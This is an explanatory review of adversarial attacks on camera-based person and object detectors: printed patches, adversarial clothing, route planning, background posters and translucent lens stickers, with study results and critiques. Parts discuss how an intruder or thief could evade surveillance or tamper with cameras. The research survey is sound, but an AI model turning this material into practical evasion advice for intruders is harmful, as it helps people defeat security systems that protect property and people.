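In a building that should be empty at night, people may look at the camera feed only when the detector triggers an alarm, and no alarm sounds if it misses an intruder. Hiding from the detector doesn't necessarily hide someone's identity, though. The patterns cover the torso or the clothes and leave the face visible, so separate software that searches the frame for faces could still find and recognise the wearer.

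### How a person disappears from the results

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks YOLOv2, a popular detector that processes the whole image in a single pass. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid of cells, each 32 by 32 pixels, and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and a score for each class of object, such as person or dog. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 13 by 13 cells, so it produces 845 candidate boxes.

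Most of these boxes contain nothing, so the software discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap, it keeps only the most confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression. If $O$ is the set of candidates that fit a particular person and $\tau$ is the threshold, that person disappears from the results when

$$\max_{i \in O}\; p_i^{\text{obj}} \times p_i^{\text{person}} < \tau$$

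Here $p_i^{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score of candidate $i$ and $p_i^{\text{person}}$ is its score for the class "person". An attacker can lower either score or both, but must do so for every candidate in $O$. In a typical detector, hundreds or thousands of candidates overlap with an object, and if a pattern suppresses only the best box, non-maximum suppression selects another one. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that this makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier, which gives one answer per image.

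The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold makes people harder to hide but causes more false alarms, so a success rate for this kind of attack means little unless the threshold is known.

### The cardboard square of 2019

Thys and colleagues designed a pattern for a cardboard square, 40 cm on each side, that a person holds in front of their body. They had white-box access to YOLOv2. They pasted the pattern over pedestrians in a collection of photographs and adjusted it until the detector's scores fell. They varied its size, angle and brightness during this process so that it would work on average across these conditions. This was harder than earlier attacks on stop signs because people vary in appearance, while stop signs all look alike.

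The team compared three objectives: lowering the person score, the objectness score, or the product of the two. They then pasted the finished patterns into photographs not used in the design and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| Pattern over the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the person score | 77.58% |
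| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100 per cent by definition, because the team used the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Random noise hid about 13 per cent of people by covering part of them, so most of the best pattern's effect came from its design.

Lowering the person score worked badly because it tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One of the team's designs came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Such a design is also less likely to work on a detector that was not trained to recognize teddy bears. Lowering the objectness score avoids this problem because it suppresses the box itself, whatever label it would have had.

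Even with the best pattern, the detector still found about one person in four. In most of these failures, the pattern was not centred on the person, although it had been during design. The team also filmed people holding a printed copy and reported that it seemed to work quite well as long as they held it in the right position, but gave no success rate.

Thys and colleagues also reported that their patterns did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different structure, such as Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. A pedestrian usually cannot find out which kind of detector a camera's operator uses. But they can photograph the location, and Thys and colleagues expected that using footage of the target scene would produce a better pattern for it.

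### From cardboard to clothing

Clothing is less awkward than a board, but it creases and moves with the body. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how a shirt's fabric deforms as its wearer walks, and designed the pattern to work despite these deformations. They filmed two or three people walking together, one of them in the printed shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes.

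Their shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57 per cent of frames, compared with 37 per cent without the model of creases. When the team recomputed the 2019 design on their own footage and printed it on a shirt of the same style, it worked in only 18 per cent of frames. These results depend on a detection threshold of 0.7, much higher than the 0.4 used in the cardboard experiment, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.6 would count as hidden.

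The shirt worked well up to an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres. Success dropped significantly at 30 degrees, when part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. The shirt worked in 63 per cent of frames when the wearer ran in place, but only 32 per cent when they sat. Busy backgrounds mattered less, and the shirt still worked in 54 per cent of frames at a crowded crossroads.

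Surveillance cameras often hang well above head height, which makes these limits more restrictive. Suppose a camera is 3.5 metres above the ground and the pattern is on an upright chest at 1.3 metres. From a straight-line distance of 4 metres, the camera looks down at the pattern at an angle of about 33 degrees. The angle falls to 20 degrees only at about 6.4 metres. If the 20-degree limit applies vertically as well as horizontally, the wearer is never within both limits at once.

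*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed changes in the camera's horizontal viewing angle. A camera to one side of a person sees only a fragment of a pattern on the chest. Repeating the pattern all over the garment doesn't fully solve the problem, because the camera then sees fragments of several copies. The team therefore designed a texture in which every part works by itself. A tailor made it into T-shirts, skirts and dresses, and three people wore each garment while turning slowly in front of a camera.

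The texture hid its wearer from YOLOv2 almost every time from the front and from behind, but was less effective from the side, where the camera sees less fabric. The amount of fabric also explains the differences between garments. The dress hid its wearer in 89.3 per cent of frames, the T-shirt in 77.1 per cent and the skirt in 28.7 per cent, averaged over all angles and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The camera was only 2 metres away and 1.38 metres above the ground, roughly at chest height, so these results don't show how well the clothes would work under a camera on a lamp post.

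Wu and colleagues focused on detectors unknown to the attacker. They measured the effect with average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and a stronger attack lowers the score. A pattern designed for YOLOv2 and pasted into photographs reduced that detector's score from 63.6 to 10.7 per cent. It also reduced YOLOv3's score from 81.6 to 18.1 per cent and that of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5 per cent, although the team had used neither detector to design it. With a plain grey rectangle in the same place, these two detectors scored 65.6 and 50 per cent, so covering the body accounts for only some of the drop.

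Patterns designed for Faster R-CNN transferred much less well to YOLO detectors. But every pattern worked on a copy of its target that the team had retrained from scratch. In a digital attack, an attacker who knows only a detector's design could therefore do about as well as one who has the trained model. Tong and colleagues also found that knowing the architecture was a large advantage in attacking face recognition.

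The team photographed a person in printed shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but the patterns lost most of their ability to fool other detectors once they were printed and photographed. To find out what had weakened them, the team dressed small printed photographs of people in paper versions of the patterns. These "paper dolls" had no creased fabric, yet the patterns worked only slightly better on them than on full-size posters. The team concluded that the camera caused most of the loss, through pixelation, compression and image processing.

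Accounting for creases when designing the pattern raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' T-shirt experiment, but made the patterns worse in Wu and colleagues' tests. This may be because Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt moved, whereas Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, which made a good pattern harder to find.

The next table compares digital and physical results. Unlabeled percentages are the share of frames or photographs in which the detector missed the person.

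| Attack | Detector | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard square, 2019 | YOLOv2 | 73.5% | Filmed but not counted |
| 2019 design on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| 2019 design on a T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| T-shirt, 2020 | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| T-shirt, 2020 | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| T-shirt, 2020, on the detector not used in the design | YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN | 10–13% | Not given |
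| Sweatshirt, 2019 | YOLOv2 | Average precision falls from 63.6% to 10.7% | About 50% |
| Full-garment texture, T-shirt, 2022 | YOLOv2 | Average precision falls from 100% to 36.2% | 77.1% |

The teams used different thresholds, distances and definitions of success, so rows can be reliably compared only within the same study. Xu and colleagues designed a shirt against both detectors at once. In digital tests, it worked in 53 per cent of frames on YOLOv2 and 47 per cent on Faster R-CNN. Shirts made for a single detector did better against that detector but worked in only 10 to 13 per cent of frames against the other. Designing for both at once therefore helps an attacker who can narrow the possibilities to a few known detectors.

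### How little of the image the attacker controls

Suppose a person fits into a rectangle 1.75 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, and holds the cardboard square facing the camera. The square then covers

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{1.75 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.16}{0.875} \approx 18.3\%$$

of the rectangle. If the rectangle fills 60 by 160 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame, the attacker's share of the whole image is

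$$0.183 \times \frac{60 \times 160}{1920 \times 1080} \approx 0.00085$$

or about 0.085 per cent. In the masked formula for attacks in front of the lens, $m$ would equal 1 for roughly 1,755 of the 2,073,600 pixels and 0 for the rest.

An attack designed for the whole frame can't survive such a reduction. It makes a faint change $\delta_i$ to every pixel $i$, and the small effects add up. For small changes, the total effect on the loss is approximately

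$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to pixel $i$. If all pixels mattered equally, keeping only the part of the design inside the square would leave about 1/1,200 of the effect. The attacker couldn't compensate by strengthening the pattern, because a pixel has only 256 brightness levels per colour. A change of two levels can grow at most about 128-fold. The attacker therefore needs a new design for the square alone, one that uses strong, visible colours.

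Such a design can still work because a detector's scores for a person depend mainly on the pixels on and around that person, and the attacker controls about 18 per cent of those. For the same reason, the pattern may hide the person who carries it but leaves a companion in ordinary clothes visible. Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the companion was still detected. Some researchers have instead placed patterns away from the person, which requires control over the surroundings.

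In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) showed that a pattern hides a person much better when it covers more of the figure. At the largest size they tested, a pasted pattern reduced the average precision of YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, to 1.64 per cent. When they shrank the pattern to a third of that scale, average precision rose to 74.6 per cent. An attacker therefore has a reason to print the pattern on a large garment, such as a dress, rather than on a badge.

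The pattern covers the same share of the figure at any distance, but it occupies fewer pixels when the person is farther away. In the example, the square has about as many pixels as a 42-by-42 image. Detection software often shrinks the frame before searching it. If the software reduces the width from 1,920 to 416 pixels and the height in proportion, the square has only about 82 pixels left, or roughly 9 by 9. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that shrinking blends neighbouring colours, which removes the fine detail many patterns rely on. They tried to reduce this loss by building patterns from larger patches of uniform colour.

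### Unknown detectors in the studies of 2025 and 2026

In Bagley and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wears or carries a pattern to evade a surveillance system's person detector. The camera may see the attacker from many angles and distances. The attacker has complete knowledge of one detector when designing the pattern, but the pattern should also work on detectors the attacker doesn't know. This reasonably describes a pedestrian who downloads a public model and hopes the operator uses a similar one.

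The team designed its patterns for YOLOv2, then pasted them into photographs and tested them on seven other detectors. The table gives the average precision for some of these detectors, and its last column shows the result for the better of the team's two patterns.

| Detector | Random pattern | 2019 pattern | 2025 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, used in the design | 92.23% | 24.97% | 16.28% |
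| YOLOv5, smallest version | 91.89% | 34.55% | 27.47% |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88.40% | 80.65% | 77.83% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 68.86% |
| DETR, a transformer | 77.68% | 51.22% | 48.89% |

Both computed patterns transferred well to the smallest YOLOv5 model but did only 8 to 11 points better than random colours on the largest. An operator who runs a bigger model is therefore considerably better protected against patterns designed for an old one, at least if the attacker does nothing more to improve transfer.

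For physical tests, the team showed the patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, which kept each pattern in exactly the same position. The team varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and viewed the figures from the side, above and below. Against the detector used to design them, the new patterns mostly did better than the 2019 one. The effect tended to weaken with distance, though not consistently. Against other detectors, the results "were not good enough to be reported". When real people wore the patterns, both the old and new designs usually failed if the wearer turned or moved away from the centre.

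This admission is probably the best available evidence about an ordinary pedestrian, who faces both a real camera and an unknown detector. The conditions also favoured the attack, because a flat laboratory screen has no creases and doesn't depend on a printer's colours.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's structure, parameters or training data and sees only its final output. The printed pattern is meant to lower the detector's confidence, shift its bounding boxes and disrupt non-maximum suppression at the same time. On one set of pedestrian photographs, patterns designed for one detector reduced the average precision of others to between 0.08 and 44.25 per cent.

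However, the comparison with earlier attacks doesn't match the stated threat model. It tests each detector with the pattern the team designed for that detector, so it shows only that the method is strong when the attacker has the right model. The measured physical tests covered distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, the last of which the team calls far-range. These distances might fit a camera at a door, but not one over a street.

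Full-body clothing gave the highest recent figures. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage pattern for a shirt and trousers and reported an average success rate of 86.2 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the 2019 pattern. Their test included ten open detectors, among them versions of YOLO from 2025 and 2026, so newer models are vulnerable too. The method needs access to the target detector's internals to compute a design.

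The 86.2 per cent comes from computer-generated images of a clothed human model against photographic backgrounds. The team used the same kind of rendered figure to design and test the pattern, which favours the attack. They also made the clothes and report that they worked at various distances and angles.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares each computed camouflage pattern with random patterns in the same colours, which separates the effect of the design from that of wearing unusual clothes. When the backgrounds changed, the best patterns still lowered the detector's average precision by up to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

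Large garments also defeat defences built against small patches. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that enlarging a patch could be enough to defeat them. In physical tests, one set of clothes evaded an undefended Faster R-CNN 96.06 per cent of the time and each of nine defended versions more than 64.84 per cent of the time. Because the defended models were all versions of the same detector, the results are strong evidence against the defences but provide little evidence about unknown detectors.

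Two further studies deal with conditions that a single photograph leaves out. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes shirts, trousers and hats designed to hide the wearer throughout a walking video. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports tests with five volunteers against detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras.

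Success rates are hard to compare even for a single pattern. Five studies tested the 2019 design on YOLOv2 with the same collection of pedestrian photographs, and they reported average precision ranging from 2.13 per cent (Hu, Kung and colleagues) to 35.2 per cent (Hu, Huang and colleagues). Thys and colleagues had reported 25.53 per cent. Part of the difference comes from how each team pasted the pattern. Hu, Kung and colleagues showed it upright without further changes, whereas Thys and colleagues varied its size, angle and brightness. A new attack's lead over an old one is therefore informative only if the same team tested both in the same way.

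Bagley and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Wang, Long and colleagues list only openly available detectors, and none of the three teams reports a test on a deployed commercial surveillance system. If a commercial product uses one of these models, an attacker could obtain a close substitute. But a product may also use a larger model, its own training images, several cameras or heavy video compression, any of which could make the pattern less effective. The published success rates don't measure how often the clothes would work against a commercial product.

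### Patterns that people would notice

The 2019 square had bright, confused colours, and holding any board towards a camera is suspicious. Guards at an entrance would notice both the colours and the board, which rules out most of the strongest patterns there. A brightly patterned shirt attracts less attention than a board because many people wear one for innocent reasons, but a guard may still remember it.

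Hu, Kung and colleagues tried to make patterns that look like ordinary pictures. They took an image generator trained on real photographs and searched its possible outputs, such as pictures of dogs, for one that also lowered the detector's scores. They limited the search to keep the pictures realistic. In a survey, 24 people marked the patterns that looked natural to them. Of these people, 8.3 per cent marked the 2019 pattern, 50 per cent marked one of Wu and colleagues' patterns, and 66.7 and 75 per cent marked two of the new patterns. In a second survey of 24 other people, all 24 marked a real photograph of a dog and 62.5 per cent marked a generated pattern.

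The natural appearance reduced the effect on all six detectors. The figures below show average precision, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Detector | 2019 pattern | Naturalistic pattern designed for that detector |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13% | 12.06% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51% | 34.93% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 10.02% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89% | 22.63% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25% | 8.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 42.47% |

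The comparison even gives the naturalistic patterns an advantage, since each was made for the detector in its row, while Thys and colleagues designed theirs only for YOLOv2. Hu, Kung and colleagues consider some loss inevitable. Detectors learn from large collections of ordinary photographs to ignore natural variations, so a more natural-looking pattern is more likely to be one they already handle well.

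The team also printed a naturalistic pattern on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer beside someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny, the detector used to design the pattern, always found the person in the ordinary shirt. Although the team had white-box access to the detector and filmed at close range, the detector still found the wearer of the printed shirt in 23.8 per cent of cases in a laboratory, 38.46 per cent in a hallway and 44.33 per cent on a balcony.

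The attacker also needs to avoid attention while wearing the pattern. The volunteers judged the patches alone, and nobody tested whether a guard would notice someone wearing one. A T-shirt with a slightly distorted dog on it would probably go unnoticed on most streets. The camouflage in *AdvTiles* may look natural because it resembles real camouflage clothing, but someone dressed in it from neck to ankle would stand out in an office.

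If only a detector is monitoring the scene, as in an empty warehouse at night, an intruder can wear the most effective pattern available, however garish. If the pattern works, a person will see it only when reviewing the recording, perhaps after a theft. The clothes may then help investigators identify the intruder, since few people own anything like them.

An intruder with nobody around to see them can also use cruder methods, as Gilmer and colleagues argued about stop signs. Hiding under a plain blanket or behind a large sheet of cardboard requires no knowledge of the detector. The main experiments compared computed patterns with ordinary clothes and with plain, random or earlier printed designs, all of which left most of the body recognisable, so they don't show whether a computed pattern hides a person better than a blanket does. The pattern's clearest advantage is in places where people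 nearby would notice a blanket but not an unusual shirt.

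## Changing the background or the lens instead of the person

An attacker who wants to look ordinary to people nearby can change the scene or the camera instead of their clothes. Anyone in a public place can choose where to stand. Placing an object in view of the camera requires access to the scene and usually some uninterrupted time there. Tampering with the camera itself is easy for a laptop thief but much harder for a pedestrian.

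### Choosing where to stand

Detectors are less confident about people in some positions than in others. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person at three distances and eight angles, with the camera at three heights. Faster R-CNN's mean confidence ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 and tended to drop when the person stood side-on. YOLOv3 missed the person in a few positions.

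The team then estimated how much a pedestrian could lower a detector's confidence by planning a route through its weak spots. They used four-hour public recordings of Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco, and compared planned routes with direct and random ones. With Faster R-CNN, the highest confidence along a route averaged 0.71 for planned routes and 0.80 for the others. With YOLOv3, the averages were 0.50 and 0.58. The reduction was similarly small for the other three detectors.

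An operator who runs Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore probably still detect the pedestrian somewhere along the route. The team didn't have anyone walk the planned routes but scored them from the average confidence for other people who had crossed each spot, so a real walker could score higher in some frames. The pedestrian also needs footage from the camera, such as from a public live stream, and has to know which detector the operator uses.

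Operators can respond by setting a separate threshold for each part of the scene. With Faster R-CNN, this raised the share of people detected from 93 to 96 per cent, but also the false positive rate from 19 to 22 per cent. Walking a slightly odd route leaves no evidence and needs no equipment, but it achieves much less than the other two kinds of control can.

### Changing only the background of a handwritten digit

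Gilmer and colleagues tested an attacker who controls everything in an image except the object. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked a defence by Madry and colleagues. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence under its own rules, which let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit. The attack left these pixels alone and could change the rest by any amount. In the masked formula for attacks in front of the lens, $m$ was 0 on the digit and a thin border around it, and 1 everywhere else. A person could still read every digit, but the defended model's accuracy under attack was 0 per cent.

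The defence failed because it was trained only on small changes. A background pixel in MNIST is normally close to 0, and the attacker could raise it to 1, more than three times the change the defence allowed for. The model also receives the digit and its background as a single list of numbers, and training on small perturbations does not teach it that the background is irrelevant.

A larger perturbation budget would not have solved the problem. By any of the usual norms, the altered images were so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. A model that gave the same answer throughout such a ball would have to label some sevens as threes. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defenses against small perturbations were unlikely to stop this attack.

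A second test drew a single line across the image at a random angle. This needed no access to the model's parameters, design or training data, and it took a median of six queries to cause an error. In both tests the attacker edits an image file, as someone might to get a forbidden picture past a social media filter. Neither test shows that repainting a wall could have the same effect.

### Swapping the background of a photograph

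Models can learn to use the background of a photograph because objects tend to appear in typical surroundings. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this with photographs of nine kinds of thing, including dogs, insects, vehicles and musical instruments. They removed the object from each picture and trained models on what remained. These models identified the kind of object missing about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

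The team then cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the model classify the object as the kind of thing that belonged to that background. A single background from an insect photograph made a model classify up to 52 per cent of non-insect objects as insects. For this test, the team only chose among ordinary backgrounds and did not compute any patterns.

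All these tests were digital, and the 87.5 per cent assumes an attacker who can try many backgrounds on each object and keep the most effective one. Random backgrounds did much less damage. Five models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy when a random background replaced one that suited the object. The least accurate of the five lost 13.6 points and the most accurate lost 7.8, consistent with the team's finding that better models generally cope better with a changed background.

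Training on objects with random backgrounds also helps. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 versions of CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text, and warns that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model was using the background. The model may, for example, be confusing two similar kinds of object. This objection applies to the drops of 6 to 14 points, although Xiao and colleagues reduced other distortions by comparing pasted pictures only with other pasted pictures. It applies less to the 87.5 per cent figure, where an error counts only if the model names the background's class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses another control, placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or noisy backgrounds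 to isolate what the object contributes.

These results probably overstate the danger for face recognition. An insect usually sits on a plant, but a person isn't tied to a particular wall or room. A small system could still learn to associate each person with a background if its developers photographed everyone in a different place, much as the ten-person network in the 2016 glasses experiment seems to have associated glasses with one man.

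### Patches that touch no object

An attacker in a real place can rarely replace the whole background, but may be able to put up a poster. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) added a small square to the corner of digital images and trained it so that a detector would treat it as the only object. A patch can affect distant objects because a detector's later layers combine information from large parts of the image. The team counted the regions that the detectors selected as likely to contain an object and found them concentrated around the patch.

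The patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (average precision averaged over all kinds of object) from 75.1 to 2.9 per cent. (The lower figure is 0 in the text but 2.9 in the detailed results.) The team reports that YOLO's score fell from 65.7 per cent to 0, but the scores it lists for the 20 kinds of object average about 3.4 per cent. Moving a patch to random positions barely changed its effect.

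In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out a more serious problem with these results. Liu and colleagues had not restricted their patch to colour values that an image can contain, so a printer cannot print it and a camera cannot record it. When Lee and Kolter repeated the attack with valid colours, it did only slightly better than a random image.

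They explained the weakness by the goal that Liu and colleagues had set. A detector can satisfy that goal fairly well by reporting the patch as an object while continuing to report everything else. Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects, so that each object it still found counted against the patch. They tested both methods on YOLOv3, with these results for mean average precision:

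| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch with valid colours | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

In their conclusion, Lee and Kolter describe a fall from 55.4 per cent to single digits, but this compares results at different thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the fall is from 55.4 to 13.8 per cent. They also pasted the patch at random positions, so it must sometimes have covered part of an object. The DPatch column gives a rough estimate of this effect, because a patch of the same size covers about as much. Covering objects accounts for at most 16 of the 42 points lost at the lowest threshold, and the design of the new patch accounts for the rest.

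The patch was large by the standards of a street camera. It measured between 80 and 120 pixels on each side in an image of 416 by 416, or 3.7 to 8.3 per cent of the picture. A square that covers 3.7 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 frame has sides of

$$\sqrt{0.037 \times 1920 \times 1080} \approx 277 \text{ pixels}$$

In the earlier example of a pedestrian with a cardboard square, a person 1.75 metres tall was 160 pixels high. At the same distance from the camera, 277 pixels correspond to about 3 metres, so the attacker would need a poster 3 metres high and 3 metres wide. At a quarter of that distance, a poster about 76 centimetres high and wide would be enough.

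Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The patch suppressed detections of nearby objects without covering them, even when the objects moved. They gave no success rate. It had less effect on objects farther away, and when they placed it at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant ones. It failed against objects the detector had identified with high confidence.

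Physical evidence for the original DPatch is weaker still. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists it as a purely digital attack. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a physical test with five objects, half a metre from the camera. YOLOv3's average confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.88, and one object, a cup, accounted for nearly all of the drop.

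Objects without a computed pattern can occasionally have a similar effect. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments by Rosenfeld in which moving an object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects. An attacker can't rely on this, but it means a missed detection near a new poster doesn't prove an attack.

### Filling everything behind the object

*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) also gave the attacker control of the whole background, and tested the attack on 19 object detectors. In digital tests, replacing everything around the objects with a computed pattern lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv5x, a large version of YOLOv5, from 68.9 to 26.1 per cent. Random noise in the same place lowered it to 59.3 per cent, and a pattern designed for Faster R-CNN lowered it to 52.8 per cent. A computed pattern was therefore much more effective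 than noise when the attacker had the right detector, but only modestly more effective otherwise.

In the physical test, the team stood a bottle in front of an LED screen displaying the pattern. The table shows how often two of the detectors found the bottle.

| Behind the bottle | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% | 100% |
| Random noise | 92.7% | 43.3% |
| Pattern designed for YOLOv5s | 0.3% | 60.9% |
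| Pattern designed for Faster R-CNN | 0% | 13.8% |

The pattern designed for Faster R-CNN worked on both detectors. The one designed for YOLOv5s hid the bottle almost perfectly from YOLOv5s but did worse than random noise against Faster R-CNN. So some of the apparent success against unknown detectors may come from putting any bright, busy picture behind the object. Comparing a pattern only with an ordinary background would not reveal this.

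The team chose a bottle partly because it is easier to control than a person or a vehicle. To surround a standing person in the same way, an attacker would need a screen or printed backdrop larger than the person, directly behind them from the camera's position. Someone walking past the backdrop is hidden only while it fills the area around them. The attack is also weaker when the target is among other objects, as a person on a crowded pavement would be. Most of the objects it failed to hide in the digital tests were in this position, such as people inside a bus.

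### A sticker on the lens

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), in *The Translucent Patch*, avoided the scene altogether and put a small translucent sticker on the camera's lens. It covers the same part of the picture in every frame, wherever the objects are, so a single sticker can affect all objects of a given kind. The sticker changes the picture roughly according to

$$x' = (1 - \alpha) * x + \alpha * \gamma$$

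Here $x$ is the original image, $\gamma$ is the sticker's colour at each pixel and $\alpha$ is its opacity. This resembles the masked formula, except that the mask is either 0 or 1 at each pixel, while the opacity can take any value from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore influences much of the frame but doesn't fully control any of it. The attacker also can't position fine detail accurately on a lens, so the design has to use soft, blurred shapes.

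The team wanted a detector to miss stop signs but still find everything else. They fixed the printed sticker to a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen instead of real streets. The table shows how many objects YOLOv5 missed with the sticker, out of those it had found without it.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed sticker | 42.27% | 21.54% |
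| Random sticker | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain coloured films | 93.3–98.9% | 81.6–82.7% |

The computed sticker made the detector miss about 22 percentage points more stop signs than a random sticker did, but only 2 points more of the other objects. The plain films hid far more stop signs, but they nearly blinded the camera. With the computed sticker, the system still appears to work, so the operator has less reason to inspect the camera.

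In digital tests, the sticker also worked on two detectors that the team had not used to design it. Average precision for stop signs fell from 94.31 to 54.53 per cent on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54 to 57.36 per cent on YOLOv2. Zolfi and colleagues also tested a commercial product, a Tesla Model X, but they put plain coloured films on its front camera instead of the computed sticker. With the films in place, the car's driver assistance system identified a red traffic light as green and missed a stop sign.

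A similar sticker designed to hide people could interfere with a surveillance system, though these tests targeted only stop signs. It would probably delay an alarm more often than prevent one, because in most scenes the detector found the stop sign, but very late. Late detection matters for a moving car because it needs time to brake. A burglar crossing a yard would need the detector to keep missing them until they had left.

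Zolfi and colleagues assume direct access to the lens, for example through the supply chain. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a lens attack that doesn't require knowledge of the detector's internals but assumes the same access. Someone who can reach the lens can also smear it, cover it or turn the camera away, so a sticker makes sense only if the attacker wants the camera to keep producing a plausible picture, perhaps for weeks. The operator of a fixed surveillance camera can easily check for a sticker by comparing a picture of the empty scene with an earlier one taken in similar light.

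### What face cropping leaves of the background

A laptop thief can choose any background, but cropping discards most of it. A rough calculation shows how much could remain. Suppose that the face is an ellipse and that the crop is $k$ times as wide and $k$ times as high as the face. The share of the crop outside the face is then

$$1 - \frac{\pi}{4k^2}$$

With the tightest possible crop, $k = 1$, the area outside the face makes up about 21 per cent of the image. With a crop 1.3 times as wide and high as the face, it makes up about 54 per cent. Much of this area contains hair, ears, neck and clothing, so the wall's share is smaller. Cropping removes nearly all of a room but can leave a noticeable border, whose size depends on the product.

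The background's area alone doesn't determine its influence on the result. A recogniser trained on many photographs of each person in different places is unlikely to rely much on the background, but an attacker with white-box access might still find a background pattern that changes the result. A tester could measure the background's influence by changing it behind the same face and recording how much the similarity to the template changes. The background probably influences Windows Hello less than it influences a system that feeds the whole crop into a network, because Windows Hello takes its samples around facial landmarks.

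A distant wall also appears dark in the near-infrared images used for login. The light that reaches a surface from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance. If the face is 0.5 metres from the laptop and the wall is 2 metres away, the wall receives $(0.5/2)^2$, or one sixteenth, as much light from the built-in lamp. A thief alone with the laptop could overcome this by lighting the wall or bringing a board closer.

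The background can have more influence before the software crops the image to the face, because the software has to search the whole frame to find one. A pattern that disrupts this search could make the software miss the face, but a thief gains nothing from that. A sticker on the laptop's lens doesn't help the thief either unless it makes the thief's face match the owner's, which is much harder than preventing detection. A thief who can put anything in front of the camera would do better to use a false face than a patterned wall.

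### Who controls the background in public

Putting up a poster in view of a street camera creates new risks for the attacker. The camera will usually film the person who puts it up, before the poster has any effect. Unlike a worn pattern, which leaves with the wearer, the poster also stays behind as evidence that investigators can test on the operator's detector.

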